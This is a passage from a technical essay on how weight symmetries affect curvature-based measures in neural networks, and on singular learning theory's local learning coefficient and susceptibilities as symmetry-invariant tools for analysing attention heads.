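The singular value decomposition still gives a canonical way to divide $M$ into a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, which are unique when the singular values differ. Once we fix the coordinates of the input, every equivalent pair of query and key matrices gives the same pieces. But the pieces are perpendicular by construction, so the decomposition could split one mechanism across several pieces or combine two mechanisms in one piece.

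### Dead units and rank-deficient heads

The construction fails where weights are zero or columns are linearly dependent. In the two-weight network, every orbit with a nonzero product is a curve. The point $(0,0)$ is an orbit by itself, because rescaling cannot move it. The settings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ also give an output of zero, but no rescaling connects any two of these three points.

These orbits are not properly separated either. For any small positive $\epsilon$, the settings $(1,\epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon,1)$ are equivalent, but as $\epsilon$ shrinks they approach $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are not equivalent. On the quotient, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are therefore different points, yet every neighborhood of one overlaps every neighborhood of the other, which cannot happen in a smooth space with a metric.

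Heads fail in the same way when they lose rank. Suppose a head has two columns, and both matrices are

$$W_Q=W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any $g$ that only stretches the second coordinate leaves both matrices unchanged, so the orbit has three dimensions instead of four. Replacing $W_Q$ with the identity matrix gives the same product, but no invertible $g$ can turn a rank-1 matrix into a rank-2 matrix. A single function therefore has several orbits, with different dimensions.

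Both attention metrics fail at such points. The proportional metric needs the inverse of $W_Q^\top W_Q$, which does not exist there. The product metric gives zero length to some changes that are not steps along the orbit. Da Silva and colleagues handle near-failures by adding a small multiple of the identity, $\epsilon I$, to $W_Q^\top W_Q$, and report that this does not affect their results if $\epsilon$ is small enough. But the addition is not invariant. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, it halves the squared length of a step in a weight of 0.01 but barely changes it for a weight of 1.

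Duplicate units cause another kind of failure. Splitting the two-weight network's unit into two copies gave one positive eigenvalue and three zeros. Rescaling accounts for two of the zeros, but the third remains on the quotient because one copy can contribute more and the other less without changing the function.

A critical point can even disappear in the quotient. At $(0,0)$, the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has zero gradient and Hessian eigenvalues of $1$ and $-1$, so the point is a saddle, and gradient descent slows down near it. As a function of $m=ab$, the same loss has a slope of $-1$ at $m=0$, so a researcher who looked only at the quotient would miss this obstacle to training.

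Dong and Cheng propose dividing the full parameter space into smooth pieces, each with a constant orbit dimension and a constant number of directions that change the outputs. Their theorem assumes that the action of the symmetries is proper everywhere, but this fails for a unit whose weights are all zero, because every rescaling leaves those weights unchanged. The theorem therefore cannot cover dead units, which it is partly meant to describe.

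Random weights are almost never exactly at a singular point, but training can move them there. Dong and Cheng regard such points as inherent to overparameterized networks, and Ziyin proved that a strong enough penalty on the weights puts every minimum on a mirror, where units can vanish or become identical. The quotient is therefore least reliable for networks that have learned something simpler than their size allows, the case from which singular learning theory starts.

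## A symmetry-invariant measure from singular learning theory

Quotient spaces break down at dead units and at heads that lose rank. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with such points, works in the original weight space and measures volume instead of curvature. Its central quantity measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss falls.

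### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in a small ball around a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A lower $\lambda$ means more of the nearby weights have a loss close to that of the minimum.

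The loss $a^2+b^2$ has its minimum at $(0,0)$. The weights with loss at most $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. Each curved direction contributes one half to $\lambda$, so an ordinary quadratic minimum in $d$ weights has $\lambda=d/2$.

The other loss is $(ab)^2$, which is twice the loss of the two-weight network when its task is to output zero. It vanishes along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, the area of the cross is

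$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\Big),$$

which gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$.

| Tolerance | Area for $a^2+b^2$ | Area for $(ab)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |
| Factor by which the area shrinks | 100 | 7.1 |

The loss $(ab)^2$ depends on both weights near the origin, since moving both from 0 to $t$ raises it by $t^4$. But its Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix, so a count of zero eigenvalues suggests that the loss depends on neither weight. The exponent $\lambda$ does reflect the dependence, because it is positive here and would be 0 if the loss were constant.

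When the loss is a product of even powers, each factor $w^{2k}$ has the exponent $1/(2k)$. The smallest of these exponents is $\lambda$, and $m$ is the number of factors that share it. For example, the loss $a^2b^4$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, reduces other analytic losses to such products, with a correction for how the change of variables stretches volume.

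### Why the exponent does not change

Let $\varphi$ be a smooth, invertible map that preserves the loss, with Jacobian matrix $J$. It multiplies small volumes by $|\det J|$. Near the minimum, this factor lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the new volume $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$c_1V(\epsilon)\le\tilde V(\epsilon)\le c_2V(\epsilon).$$

The map can change the constant $c$ in the volume formula, but not the powers of $\epsilon$ and the logarithm. For example, if we record $a$ in units one tenth the size, the disc becomes an ellipse with 10 times the area. One Hessian eigenvalue falls from 2 to 0.02, but the area is still proportional to $\epsilon$.

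The argument covers weight symmetries as well as changes of coordinates, because a smooth symmetry is itself an invertible map that preserves the loss. Unlike the result of Kristiadi and colleagues, it requires no metric. It does require taking the limit because, as Lau and colleagues point out, the volume at a fixed tolerance is not invariant.

The drawback of this invariance is that the sizes of the eigenvalues affect only $c$, not the coefficient $\lambda$. The two units that two invariant metrics earlier ranked in opposite orders both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$, so the coefficient cannot be used to rank them.

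A change of variables without a smooth inverse can still alter the coefficient. Lau and colleagues give the example

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

At $w=0$, where the model computes $f_2$, the loss grows as $w^{16}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac1{16}$. If the parameter were $s=w^8$, the same function would have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The coefficient therefore measures how complex a function is for a particular architecture to implement.

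### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Computing $V(\epsilon)$ directly is impractical for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near $w^*$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The second term is a localising Gaussian that keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

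$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes repeated small steps, each combining the gradient on a batch of examples, a pull towards $w^*$ and random noise.

For deep linear networks, a theorem gives the true local learning coefficient, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that nobody has derived true values for deep nonlinear networks, so the accuracy of the estimates there is unknown. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights that classifies handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues obtained estimates of about 1,000, the value for an ordinary model with 2,000 parameters.

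### Rescaling over eight orders of magnitude

Furman and Lau tested the estimator against the rescaling argument of 2017. They rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by a factor $\alpha$ and its inverse, varying $\alpha$ over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within sampling error. Lau and colleagues report the same test.

The sampler needed a preconditioner to get this result, which is a matrix that sets a separate step size for each layer. If $\alpha=10{,}000$, some curvatures grow 100 million times and others shrink by the same factor. With a single step size small enough to keep the sampler stable in the steepest direction, exploring the shallow directions would take far too long. The preconditioner's entries were $\alpha^2$ for one layer, $1/\alpha^2$ for the other and 1 elsewhere.

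They set this matrix by hand, using the value of $\alpha$ they had just applied. An ordinary trained network has no such value, and both papers say that in practice the sampler would have to learn the matrix. The test is good evidence that a well-tuned sampler can recover the invariant quantity, but it does not show that a sampler with one fixed step size would. It also covers only the rescaling of whole layers, not the rescaling of single units or the mixing of columns in an attention head.

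Preconditioning changes how the sampler moves, but not the distribution it is meant to sample. That distribution contains $\|w-w^*\|^2$, which measures distance with the default metric. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to one half only if $\gamma$ is small compared with $n\beta h$. Take $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, which are the settings in one of the language-model studies below. To second order, the two-weight network with a target product of 1 then has an estimate of 0.083 at $(1,1)$ and 0.455 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although the true coefficient is 0.5 at both. With $\gamma=1$ and $n=100{,}000$, as in some of the deep linear experiments, both estimates would be within 0.0001 of the true value.

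Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localised version has the same coefficient under certain conditions on $\gamma$. They warn that a large $\gamma$ can overwhelm the signal from the loss, and suggest values between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong.

### Coefficients for single heads

The local learning coefficient is one number for a whole neighbourhood, so it does not single out any direction or group of weights. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) obtain a number for each component. They choose a set of weights, such as one attention head, hold the other weights fixed and measure the volume within the chosen set. They can also compute the loss on different data.

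They tracked these refined coefficients while training a small two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. When they clustered the heads by the shape of their curves, the clusters matched the head types they had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules. Induction heads, for example, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

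Changing the data also revealed a difference between two induction heads. Their coefficients were nearly identical on the training data, but the second head had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Removing each head in turn confirmed that the second head mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The researchers also computed the loss on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simpler multigrams. The results led them to a previously unknown circuit in which heads in different layers work together on more complex multigrams.

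These ablation checks make the findings more convincing than the coefficients alone would. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values, and their method relies on how the curves change during training rather than on the final numbers.

### Susceptibility to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a component responds when the data change slightly. They mix a small fraction $h$ of new data into the training distribution. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$ move away from $w^*$. The susceptibility of $C$ is

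$$\chi=\frac1{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over sampled weights and $\Delta L$ is the difference between the losses on the new and old data. The covariance means that nobody has to retrain the model or sample again for each new dataset.

The new data can be a single token in its context. After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. The researchers interpret this as the head supporting the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

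They computed these values for every head in a transformer of the same design, using 20,000 tokens from each of many datasets. They then standardised each head's values and applied principal component analysis to each layer:

| Principal component | Variance explained, first layer | Variance explained, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries, with similar values for all heads |
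| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Matching brackets, less clearly |

The second component had positive weights on all five heads in the known induction circuit and negative weights on all other heads. The same separation appeared in all four training runs with different seeds.

This analysis comes closer to the grouping claim than a single coefficient does, because it identified which heads belong together. But it can only group the components researchers supply, and cannot discover a mechanism that occupies part of a head. Eigenvalue size was also a poor guide to which principal components were interesting here, since the one that identified the circuit explained less than 2% of the variance in either layer.

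*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The paper maps 780,000 susceptibility vectors, one for each token in its context, and finds clusters of tokens, not weights, for patterns such as sentence openings, mathematics and code.

### Which symmetries preserve the chosen components

A refined coefficient does not change under a linear symmetry that maps the chosen weights among themselves and the remaining weights among themselves, because the volume argument then applies within the chosen set. Query-key mixing and value-output mixing both meet this condition when the chosen weights are a whole head. Permuting heads only moves each head's coefficient to a new position. The condition also holds for a complete query matrix, because mixing changes the query and key matrices separately.

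The refined coefficient of a single column of a query matrix can change when the columns of the query and key matrices are rotated together. Suppose that a head's query and key matrices are both the $2\times2$ identity, and that the loss is $(M_{11}-1)^2$, where $M$ is their product. With everything else fixed, the first query column has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ and the second has a coefficient of 0, because the second does not affect $M_{11}$. Rotating the columns of both matrices by 45 degrees preserves $M$, but now both query columns affect $M_{11}$ and each has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$. Even an exact refined coefficient is therefore canonical only if the choice of components is canonical.

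Susceptibilities are not limits, so the localising Gaussian affects their definition as well as their estimation. If both weights in the two-weight network are treated as one component, with Baker and colleagues' settings of $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, then moving from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ makes the susceptibility to any particular example about 30 times as large, to second order. Standardising each head's values would remove a common factor like this one. It would not help if rescaling changed some directions within a head more than others, because the head's pattern of responses could then change too. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

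### Separating symmetry from unused capacity

In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) separate zero eigenvalues due to symmetry from those due to unused capacity, for the query and key matrices of one attention head. They freeze all the other weights of a transformer that processes graphs and train the head to imitate a "teacher" head whose query-key product has a known rank $r$. The query and key matrices each have $d$ rows and $k$ columns. They assume that any small change in the product affects the predictions to second order.

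If $r=k$, the only flat directions are the $k^2$ directions of query-key mixing. All the others are curved, so

$$\lambda=\frac{2dk-k^2}{2},\qquad m=1 .$$

If $r<k$, some columns are unused. Consider the balanced solution, in which the unused columns of both matrices are zero. With suitable coordinates, the loss near it behaves like

$$\|u\|^2+\|VS\|^2 ,$$

where $u$ contains the curved directions, and $V$ and $S$ are matrices of sizes $(d-r)\times(k-r)$ and $(k-r)\times(d-r)$. The second term is a matrix version of $(ab)^2$. The Hessian is zero along $V$ and $S$, but changing both at once can raise the loss. The remaining coordinates run along the orbit and do not affect the loss at all.

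For a head with 768 rows and 64 columns per matrix, the formulas give:

| | Product of rank 64 | Product of rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Curved directions | 94,208 | 48,128 |
| Directions along the orbit | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Other directions with zero curvature | 0 | 47,104 |
| Local learning coefficient | 47,104 | 35,712 |

The rank-32 head has 50,176 zero eigenvalues, but only 3,072 of them correspond to moving along the orbit. Half the number of curved directions is 24,064, which is too low for the coefficient because it leaves out the term $\|VS\|^2$. Subtracting all 4,096 mixing directions from the number of weights and halving the result gives 47,104, which is too high. The split is not completely clean, because mixing the unused columns with one another leaves the solution unchanged but still acts on $V$ and $S$.

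The coefficient can be used without first removing the symmetries, because directions along the orbit contribute nothing to it. Finite symmetries, such as permutations, create no flat directions and do not change it either. Varadarajan and colleagues also prove that every point on the orbit of the balanced solution has the same coefficient and multiplicity. They report only theoretical results and suggest using these exact values to test samplers.

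However, equivalent weights on different orbits can have different coefficients. Varadarajan and colleagues do not compute the coefficient for the other solutions with the same product, but one case follows from their formula. In this case, the unused query columns are linearly independent of each other and of the used ones, and the unused key columns stay at zero. Near this solution $V$ has full rank, so $\|VS\|^2$ behaves like $\|S\|^2$ and every entry of $S$ is a curved direction. For the rank-32 head, the coefficient rises from 35,712 to 35,840, although the head computes the same function.

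The coefficient is therefore constant along an orbit, but the function alone does not determine it. One possible convention is to use the lowest value among all the weight settings that compute the function, much as Watanabe's original global coefficient is the lowest value among all the best-fitting weights. A penalty on the squared weights would also favour the balanced solution here.
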